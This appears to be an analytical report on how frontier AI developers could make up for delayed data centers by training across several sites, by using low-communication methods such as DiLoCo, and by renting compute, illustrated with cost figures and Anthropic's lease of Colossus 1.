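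The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives 1.8 million steps. To finish in about 100 days, each step can take about 4.8 seconds. The design allows up to 0.25 seconds more per step for the sites to combine their gradients, which would add at most about 5% to the run's length.

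At two bytes per value, the gradients total 1.1 petabits. A link of 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites could send them in about 0.19 seconds. The trip around the ring adds 0.024 seconds, bringing the total to about 0.22 seconds. This estimate assumes that no transfers overlap with calculation, so a real run could lose less time.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 0.2% of the cost of the data centers, which would take about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the GPU racks. The estimate doesn't list transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Epoch AI assumes 800 gigabits per second per channel, so each link needs 7,500 channels with a transceiver at both ends, or about 345,000 transceivers for the whole ring. If each cost $5,000, a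 price assumed here only for illustration, they would add $1.7 billion. The network would then cost about five times Epoch AI's figure, but only about 2% as much as the buildings.

The assumed batch size matters more. Epoch AI extrapolated it from published experiments, and it is 17 times the largest batch that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. If batches above 100 million tokens proved wasteful, the run would need 20 million steps, each with only 0.43 seconds of calculation. Combining gradients for 0.22 seconds after every step would then make the run about 50% longer, unless the developer ran the transfers during calculation or built a much faster network.

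Despite these uncertainties, the design gives good reason to think that bandwidth and distance don't rule out a multi-gigawatt run. It also assumes a demanding case, in which all the compute goes to pre-training. In practice, developers would use much of it for reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, which separate sites can do with less communication.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power. Each new site needs its own permits, workers and materials, and long links between sites can fail. A single campus also works with almost any training method, including future ones that may require more communication than data parallelism does. The main advantage of many sites is that utilities can supply them more easily, since grid connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months to process.

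### When more chips stop helping

A developer can always make a batch larger, but beyond the critical batch size, the extra data barely improves each update. Li and colleagues put the critical size for recent large language models at tens of millions of tokens. A batch of 67 million tokens contains about 8,200 texts of 8,192 tokens each, so at most 8,200 copies of the model can work on different texts. With 100,000 chips, each copy would have about 12. With two million chips, each would have about 240, and the developer would have to split each copy more finely, using the methods that need the fastest links.

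Adding chips also shortens the calculation in each step, but not the data transfers. The next table keeps the batch size fixed, starts from the 10-second step in the earlier example, and adds half a second of communication that can't overlap with the calculation.

| Chips | Time per step | Training speed | Slack gained | Slack with no communication delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10.5 s | 1× | 0 months | 0 months |
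| 200,000 | 5.5 | 1.9× | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 400,000 | 3.0 | 3.5× | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| 1 million | 1.5 | 7× | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 2 million | 1.0 | 10.5× | 17.5 | 22.3 |

Even with unlimited chips, the run could be at most 21 times as fast as at the start. The real limit would probably be lower, because dividing each copy among more chips also adds communication within each site. Faster links would raise the limit, as would doing more of the transfers while the chips are computing.

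Training on more data allows larger batches, but the number of steps still grows. In the experiments that Epoch AI used, the critical batch size grew with the square root of the amount of data. With four times as much data, batches can be twice as large, but the run still needs twice as many steps. Each step then has to take half as long for the run to finish in the same number of days. Methods such as DiLoCo partly ease this constraint by combining updates less often, but they change how the model learns.

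Slow chips become a bigger problem too, since every step has to wait for the slowest chip. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes a ByteDance run in which a few slow chips gradually reduced utilization from 40% to 30%. But sites don't need equal numbers of chips. A campus with 75,000 GPUs can take a batch three quarters as large as one with 100,000 of the same GPUs. The same approach should work for a site with H100s and another with Blackwells, as long as the developer estimates their actual speeds well. Meta's researchers leave combinations of different chip generations to future work.

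### How much delay can it cover?

Suppose a developer planned to train on 200,000 chips at a new campus. The chips have arrived but the campus is late, and the developer has three older sites that can each power 70,000 chips. If it could use only one site, its training compute would fall short by a factor of 2.9, equal to almost eight months of trend growth. Together, the three sites could power all 200,000 chips. If spreading the run across them slowed it by 4%, as in Nvidia's test, the shortfall would equal about a week of trend growth.

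The table gives the slack from linking equal sites, compared with using just one. The gain is smaller if most of the developer's chips are in one place. The 85% column is a deliberately pessimistic assumption, because nobody has published the loss for a very large run over a long distance.

| Equal sites in the run | Slack at 96% of single-site efficiency | Slack at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9 months | 4.0 months |
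| 3 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

A small extra site is hardly worth adding. If it provides 10% more chips but slows the whole run by 4%, the developer gains less than two weeks.

The table assumes that chips at the other sites are available for the run. Usually they are already being used for experiments or to serve users, so the developer has to cut back on that work. Companies that already train across sites, such as Google and Meta, have also used part of this extra capacity in their normal growth. They can gain more only by adding sites that their runs don't yet use.

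Developers may soon need several sites even if chips and data centers arrive on time. If training compute grows 5× a year from Grok 4's level, a 100-day run in January 2028 would need two or three sites the size of Meta's Hyperion. The same amount of training would take more than seven months at Hyperion alone.

A developer can respond to a sudden delay by spreading a run over several data centers only if most of the network between them already exists. Patel and colleagues found plenty of unused fiber in most US cities in 2024, and cables also run along many roads, railways and power lines. Using this fiber still requires transceivers and switches, and long routes need amplifiers every 60 to 100 km. Where there is no spare fiber, the developer has to get permits and dig trenches, which make up most of the cost of a new route. A developer could plausibly link two campuses in the same metropolitan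 area within a six-month delay, but a new route across several states would probably be finished too late to help.

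## Can sites with weak connections train one model together?

Data centers without a fast link between them can still train one model if they exchange updates less often. In ordinary data parallelism, the sites combine their gradients at every step. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that DiLoCo adapts an idea from federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on data that never leaves them.

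### How DiLoCo works

All sites start with the same parameters, θ. Each site then takes *H* steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). Site *m* ends up with parameters θₘ and sends the difference:

**Δₘ = θ − θₘ**

With *M* sites, the average difference is Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)/M. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses this average to update the old parameters:

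**θ_new = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)**

Every site continues from θ_new. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which repeats part of the changes from earlier rounds. If those changes also lowered the parameter, it might end up at 0.89. Momentum gave much better models than simple averaging in the original DiLoCo experiments.

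In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model on 100,000 H100s, each step takes 10 seconds and produces 16 terabits of gradients. If the chips are split between two sites and *H* is 24, the sites exchange 16 terabits every 240 seconds instead of every 10, and average traffic falls from 1.6 terabits per second (Tbps) to 67 gigabits per second (Gbps). But the sites stop training during each exchange. To lose no more than 5% of their time, they have to finish it in 12 seconds, which requires a 1.3 Tbps link.

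Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, removes most of these pauses. It divides the model into fragments, which the sites exchange at different times. The sites keep training while a fragment is being sent and apply the combined update a few steps later. With 24 fragments and an *H* of 24, they exchange one fragment per step, so traffic is nearly constant.

| Method | Data per exchange | Link needed |
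|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, pausing for up to 5% of the time | 16 terabits every step | 32 Tbps |
| DiLoCo, pausing for up to 5% of the time | 16 terabits every 24 steps | 1.3 Tbps |
| Streaming DiLoCo, no pauses | 0.67 terabits every step | 67 Gbps |
| Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers | 0.17 terabits every step | 17 Gbps |

The figures here are original calculations for the example. Data parallelism that overlaps transfers with the gradient calculation would need 2.4 Tbps, still 36 times as much as Streaming DiLoCo. Even with a million H100s and one-second steps, Streaming DiLoCo would need only 670 Gbps, and a single optical channel can carry 800 Gbps. The developer could probably lease that capacity on an existing route rather than build a new one.

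### The cost of splitting a run

DiLoCo saves bandwidth but lowers quality somewhat, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Google's researchers found that the changes from different groups of chips point in almost unrelated directions. Averaging four such changes produces one only about half as long as each of them.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with exchanges every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower their loss (prediction error) was than with ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of data.

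| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Larger models lose less performance when a run is split, and with two groups the largest ones did slightly better than with ordinary training. A single group using DiLoCo's outer optimizer did just as well at 10 billion parameters, so the gain doesn't come from splitting the run, and a developer with one site could get it too.

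A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. In Charles and colleagues' fitted curves, loss falls with the 0.095th power of model size, and compute grows with the square of model size because larger models also get more data. Training a 10-billion-parameter model across four groups therefore takes about 6% more compute to match the loss of ordinary training, or 11% more to match a single group with the outer optimizer. With eight groups and 2.4 billion parameters, matching ordinary training takes about 25% more compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a higher estimate, 1.5× the compute for going from one group to eight, partly because it compares eight groups with one DiLoCo group.

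DiLoCo also works well with larger batches, which eases the limit on adding chips to synchronous runs. According to the fitted curves, the best batch size for a 10-billion-parameter model is about three times the ordinary size with two groups and between four and five times with four groups. The best learning rate for the outer optimizer hardly depends on model size, so a developer can find it with little compute on small models before starting a large run.

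### Training without waiting for slow sites

With Streaming DiLoCo, every site still has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a version that removes this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer collects one fragment of the model at a time from the learners that are ready, combines their changes and sends the result back. A learner that is offline misses the round and catches up later.

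The syncer needs only one learner to proceed, but it allows the others a short grace period when there is time to spare. It then weights each learner's change by

**tokens processed × tokens per step**

counted since the learner last received an update for that fragment. If one learner has done 24 steps of 10 million tokens and another has done 12 steps of the same size, the second gets half the weight. If the second has instead done 24 steps of 5 million tokens, it gets only a quarter, although it has processed the same amount of data. The idea is that a change based on more data per step is more reliable.

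New sites can join during a run, which helps when a data center opens late. In ordinary data parallelism, the run waits while the new site receives about three times the model's size in parameters and optimizer data. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a new learner copies this data from another learner while the rest keep training. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the researchers added learners for part of the run but kept the total compute the same. Doubling the number of learners during those periods shortened training by 25%, with similar benchmark scores. Data parallelism took 2% longer with the same extra chips, because it lost time to reconfiguration and slower exchanges.

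### The run across four regions

Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 Gbps, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a post on Google DeepMind's site. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one data center.

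Douillard also reports that the run was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large synchronous run would have reserved much more bandwidth. The better comparison is with the run in a single data center, and it shows that distance made almost no difference.

The paper reports only speeds for the 12-billion-parameter run. Douillard's post gives an average benchmark accuracy of 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training, but that result comes from separate experiments with Google's Gemma 4 models, apparently one with 5 billion parameters. The 0.3-point difference is about as large as the random variation between such runs.

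A frontier model would need faster links than these. At 16 bits per parameter, the average fragment of the 12-billion-parameter model is 8 gigabits, which takes about 2 to 4 seconds to send at 2 to 5 Gbps. A fragment of a trillion-parameter model would take 2 to 6 minutes, much longer than the 10-second training steps in the earlier example. Rounding the changes to 4 bits would cut the sending time to a quarter. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, rounding to 4 bits raised loss by 0.09%, while rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

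### Old and new chips in one run

A developer that fills a gap with older chips often ends up with different generations at different sites. The Decoupled DiLoCo team tested a mix of chips with eight learners, four on each of two kinds of TPU. One kind was v5p. The other was v6e according to the paper's table and Douillard's post, but v5e according to the paper's text. The team adjusted the number of chips per learner to allow for differences in memory. The slowest learner was then 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation in speed.

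They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens in three ways:

| Syncer's rule | Useful working time | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed with the first learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed after a grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With the grace period, the chips never sat idle and the model was about as good as when every learner waited. Without it, the syncer usually combined changes from only one learner at a time, and the scores on image tasks fell by almost a third.

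A Blackwell trains more than twice as fast as an H100, a much larger gap than the one in this test. But a developer can make the learners run at similar speeds by putting about 2.2 H100s in one for every Blackwell in another, and older chips use the same amount of power however they are connected. The more serious limitation is that the test used only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a millionth of Grok 4's training compute.

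### Failures in very large runs

Splitting a run also limits the disruption from chip failures, even when all the chips are in one place. In an ordinary run, one failed chip can stop all the others. Google's large runs are elastic, so they can drop the affected chips and continue with the rest, but the whole run still pauses while it reorganizes. With Decoupled DiLoCo, only the learner with the failed chip pauses.

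The researchers simulated runs in which each chip failed once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, a chip would fail about every 13 seconds. The table shows goodput, the share of the chips' time spent on useful work.

| Setup | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One elastic group | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 89% | 73% |
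| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

At 2.4 million chips, going from 40% to 86% would more than double useful compute, equal to 5.7 months of trend growth. At 150,000 chips, the gain is equal to less than one month.

Only the failures and chip counts were simulated at this scale. The physical experiments used thousands of chips, and the researchers shrank the batches to imitate the effect of failures on a larger run. They also chose the failure rate arbitrarily. If each chip failed once every five years instead, a run on 2.4 million chips would have about as many failures as the simulated runs had with 480,000. One elastic group would then reach roughly 70–80%, leaving much less room for Decoupled DiLoCo to improve on it. Douillard's post makes the advantage look larger by comparing Decoupled DiLoCo's 88% at 1.2 million chips with the 27% for conventional training that isn't elastic, rather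 than the 58% for an elastic run.

### How far the evidence reaches

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper's largest controlled comparison of quality used a 9-billion-parameter model. Trained with eight learners, the model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 under data parallelism. Results were more uneven after post-training. A 5-billion-parameter model scored 18.6 on a knowledge test, compared with 21.4 under data parallelism, but 35.4 on school mathematics, compared with 23.8. Differences this large in both directions suggest that the tests were too noisy to reveal a small loss of quality.

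*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest model trained with a related method. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Each participant used at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs over an ordinary internet connection and could join or leave at any time.

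The participants exchanged changes every 30 steps. To compress them, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That takes 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send all the values at 32 bits. Each participant also kept a running record of what it had left out and added this to later changes, which is probably why 2-bit values worked here but failed in Google's test. With the same settings, two sites training the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would need less than 1 Gbps.

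The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on almost twice as much data. The new model did worse on several tests of common sense, scoring 80.6 on one of them against LLaMA-2's 84.3. These results show that the method can produce a competent model of this size. But because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and had different training data, they don't show how much better the new model would have been with ordinary training on the same data.

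Several newer variants mainly reduce communication further. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the timing of exchanges. It needed 73 exchanges where DiLoCo used 100 and reached slightly lower loss, but its effect on total training time was less clear. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies agree only approximately, so the sites wait less and a failed exchange does less harm. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) deals with exchanges that compete with a company's other workloads. For a developer with large data centers, however, DiLoCo already makes communication a small burden. Testing how DiLoCo affects quality at 100 or 1,000 times the present scale would be more valuable than reducing communication further, and no leading developer appears to have disclosed such a test. Douillard's post presents Decoupled DiLoCo as one of several approaches Google is exploring and names no frontier model trained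 this way.

### Training over the public internet

Low-communication methods have made it possible to train models on chips that belong to many different people. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years with ordinary data parallelism, but it thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible with low-communication methods and heavy compression.

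Gathering enough chips is the harder part. The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20× a year since 2020, against 5× for frontier training, but at the end of 2025 it was still about 1,000 times less than frontier runs used. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks such projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

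It bases this partly on the size of earlier volunteer projects. The largest so far is Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. At its peak, it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, or 4% of Grok 4's training compute. The Bitcoin network is a more optimistic comparison, because it pays its participants. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same amount of money could build an AI data center able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer with late hardware can't count on finding that much capacity among volunteers, and Epoch AI expects the largest companies to keep building their own, more efficient data centers. The low-communication methods are more useful to those companies, which may already own large sites without fast links between them.

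### What isolated sites can add

In the earlier example of a late campus, the developer spread 200,000 chips over three older sites. If no fast links connect those sites, the developer can use DiLoCo instead of synchronous training. Judging by the results for 10-billion-parameter models, the loss of quality would equal at most about three weeks of trend growth.

The next table compares other numbers of equal sites with a single site, using the same reasoning. The last column subtracts the extra compute needed to make up for lower quality.

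| Equal sites | Extra compute for the same quality | Slack before the deduction | Slack after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0% | 5.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 4 | 6–11% | 10.3 | 9.6–9.9 |
| 8 | 25–50% | 15.5 | 12.5–13.8 |

The estimated penalty for using eight sites may be too high for a frontier model, since the penalty shrank as models grew in the experiments. But frontier models use thousands of times more compute than those experiments did, and an unexpected problem at that scale could ruin a very expensive run. A developer can reduce the risk by using fewer, larger learners. For example, eight sites that form four well-connected pairs can run as four learners, with ordinary data parallelism inside each pair.

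This slack comes from the same chips as the slack from fast links, so the two can't be added. If two sites have a fast link, synchronous training at 96% efficiency gives 4.9 months of slack, nearly as much as DiLoCo, without changing how the model learns. DiLoCo is worth the risk mainly for sites that the developer couldn't otherwise include.

Weakly connected sites can also contribute to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that score well. A remote site can generate solutions with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. It sends back mostly text and receives new parameters while it works. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect, a company that organizes training over the internet, used more than 800 machines this way for its INTELLECT-2 model. The machines that generated solutions used four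 times as much compute as those that updated the model. A developer could therefore generate solutions at its weakly connected sites and keep its best-connected chips for pre-training.

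## How much capacity can be rented, and from whom?

A developer whose own hardware is late can also rent someone else's. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis, from SpaceX, a direct competitor, and expected to be using it within the month. SpaceX had bought xAI, which built the site to train its Grok models.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so most of their rented capacity is already part of the compute trend. A rental helps cover a delay only if the developer had not planned on it and can use it before the late hardware arrives.

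### Hours, clusters and whole sites

Cloud companies rent chips by the hour to on-demand and spot customers, who can leave at any time. Spot prices change with demand. Customers can also reserve a cluster, which is a fixed set of connected chips, for an agreed term. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) lists one- and two-year terms for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. The largest customers lease whole data centers for many years, often before they are built.

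| Kind of rental | Usual commitment | Soonest start | Can it carry a frontier run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand or spot hours | None | The same day, if chips are free | No |
| Reserved cluster | One or two years | Weeks, if the provider has the chips | Only if it is one of the few very large clusters |
| Lease of a working site | Several years, sometimes with an early exit | One or two months | Yes, if its chips and network suit training |
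| Lease of a site still to be built | Five to ten years | A year or more | Yes |

The starting times are rough estimates based on recent deals. CoreWeave, a large cloud provider, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware before customers could use it, but by late 2025 it needed only weeks.

Hourly rentals can't be used for a frontier training run, which needs a hundred thousand or more chips on a fast network for months. But a developer can move small experiments or some of its users' requests to chips rented by the hour and keep its large clusters for training.

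### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

Anthropic was short of chips because demand had grown much faster than it planned. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew at a rate of 80× a year in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned for 10× (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). This left Anthropic in the same position as a developer whose data center is late, needing chips before the ones it had ordered would arrive.

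Colossus 1 offered more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. A 25% increase in a developer's fleet equals 1.7 months of trend growth. A single training run using the whole site for 100 days at 40% utilization could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Grok 4's training compute.

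The deal soon grew. SpaceX disclosed on May 20 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The price also covered part of Colossus 2, which brought the total to about 325,000 GPUs. The payments come to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, and about $5.30 per GPU-hour. In March, an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour, though some of SpaceX's GPUs were newer and faster.

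By October the companies had amended their agreements several times. Anthropic would now pay about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, which it expected in December, and up to $120.5 billion in total over terms running into 2029 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

This much capacity was available quickly because the site was already running and its owner had trouble using it. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had problems with network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* likewise attributes the lease to the site's mix of chip types, which made it poorly suited to training Grok. A mix of chips is less of a problem for inference, because each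 server can answer requests without waiting for slower ones elsewhere.

### Capacity for users can free chips for training

Anthropic rented Colossus 1 to serve its users. In its announcement, quoted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center*, Anthropic promised more capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. Anthropic's Tom Brown wrote that the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus", as Techopedia reported. Meanwhile, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, according to its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026).

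Renting chips to serve users can still make a training run larger, because it frees chips the developer already has. Suppose a developer has 600,000 H100e serving users and another 600,000 for research and training. It rents 300,000 more and moves half of its users' requests there. If demand stays the same, this frees 300,000 H100e for training, and the developer can pick the chips best suited to it. For Anthropic, those might be the Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which provided around 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud companies, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That software should make such swaps easier.

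If demand rises by as much as the developer rents, the rental frees no chips for training. It only saves the developer from choosing between turning users away and taking chips from training. This is probably closer to what happened at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, given how far usage had outgrown its plans. Training still benefits, because it keeps chips it might otherwise have lost.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google as tenants

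OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and it added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. It uses its rented capacity for both training and inference. Renting from several providers makes OpenAI less exposed to a delay at any one of them. But it reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, so much of this capacity was part of its plans long before any delay.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, yet it signed large deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025 onward. By outside estimates, Meta was using roughly half of its own AI chips in mid-2025 to select posts and ads for its social networks.

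Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. It rents chips to Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google also rents from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI. If even the company with the most chips needs a competitor's, few large owners are likely to have much to spare. It isn't clear how Meta and Google divide their rented capacity between training and serving users, but both could shift capacity between the two.

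### How large is the pool?

Epoch AI estimates the capacity that five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025, whether they rented it or got it from a parent company:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
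| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure comes from the company's own reports of its power capacity. Anthropic's is less certain because it relies on an estimate of 1.4 GW in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had reason to understate a competitor's capacity. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips.

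Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but not all of that compute was running. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100e were in operation; if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic 15–20%. The medians in the table, which Epoch AI published later, add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so whether the developers' share was below half depends on how quickly cloud companies install their chips.

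Other customers were therefore using between 6 and 10 million H100e for smaller language models, open models, image generation, biology and recommendation systems. A run on 200,000 H100e would need only 2–3% of this capacity, but to get it, a developer has to outbid those customers or wait for their contracts to end.

The two largest tenants have been expanding faster than the world's stock as a whole. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 390,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic's grew from about 210,000 to 1.2 million in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, while the world's stock tripled.

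In the latest figures, from November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity because better chips lower the cost of each H100e over time, while the higher rents of 2026 have raised it.

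### How long the headroom could last

OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips only until they use most of it. Epoch AI illustrates this with a simple calculation. Suppose that the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow 4× a year while the total grows 3×. After *t* years, their share is

**20% × (4/3)^t**

The share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, so the assumed growth rates have to change before then.

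The table shows results under different assumptions. The rows after the first are this report's own calculations. The 2.6× growth in the world's computing capacity is Epoch AI's figure, from its November 2026 update.

| Starting share | Developers' growth per year | World growth per year | Years until the share doubles | Years until it reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
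| 15% | 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| 40% (five developers) | 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Small differences in growth rates change the answer by years, so five years is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The calculation assumes that both rates stay constant, that chipmakers don't expand faster in response to the extra demand, and that other users give up their chips when outbid. The last assumption is doubtful for companies such as Google and Meta, which need chips for their own products, and for Chinese companies, which are unlikely to rent theirs to American developers.

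Going from 20% to 80% of the world's compute would quadruple the two companies' capacity, which equals 10.3 months of trend growth. They could do this only once, and spread over five years it comes to about two months a year. The companies already rely on this gain for their normal growth, so they can't count all of it again as protection against delays.

Once the largest developers can't increase their share of the industry's computing capacity, their own capacity can grow only as fast as the industry's total. For them to keep growing 4× a year, the industry would then have to more than double its spending on chips and data centers every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

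### What renting costs

Epoch AI estimates that rental prices rose about 30% early in 2026. Even so, an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, compared with about $3 in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024.

Prices kept rising after that, especially for newer chips. These are hourly prices from later in 2026:

| Date | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 7 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
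| Mid-October | $2.74 in transactions, $3.53 advertised | | |
| Late November | | about $6.50 | $9.52 |

The September prices come from the trading platform Ornn, as reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The H100's rental price had risen 22% in a month, apparently because companies that couldn't get newer chips were renting older ones. Both October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and they differ because they measure different things. The B200 price for November is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). B200 and H200 prices both seem to have risen by about 40% in less than three months, although the sources differ.

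In one sign of relief, SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters in late November from about $15 an hour to $10–12, close to what it charges large customers such as Anthropic and Google, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%*, a Chinese report on SemiAnalysis research. The new price was still above the market price for a B200.

At $9.52 an hour each, renting 100,000 B200s for a four-month run would cost $2.7 billion. That is about a fifth of what Anthropic spends on compute in four months, so the largest developers can afford it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also found, based on Anthropic's expansion, that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. High prices matter more for smaller companies, which may have to give up their chips.

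Compute rented at short notice costs extra. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its total, and said it cost significantly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. Using the company's filing, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

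### Long contracts and short notice

To get cheaper capacity, a developer has to commit for many years. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. The contracts with Amazon run until 2036 and the others until 2033. According to Zinner, Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

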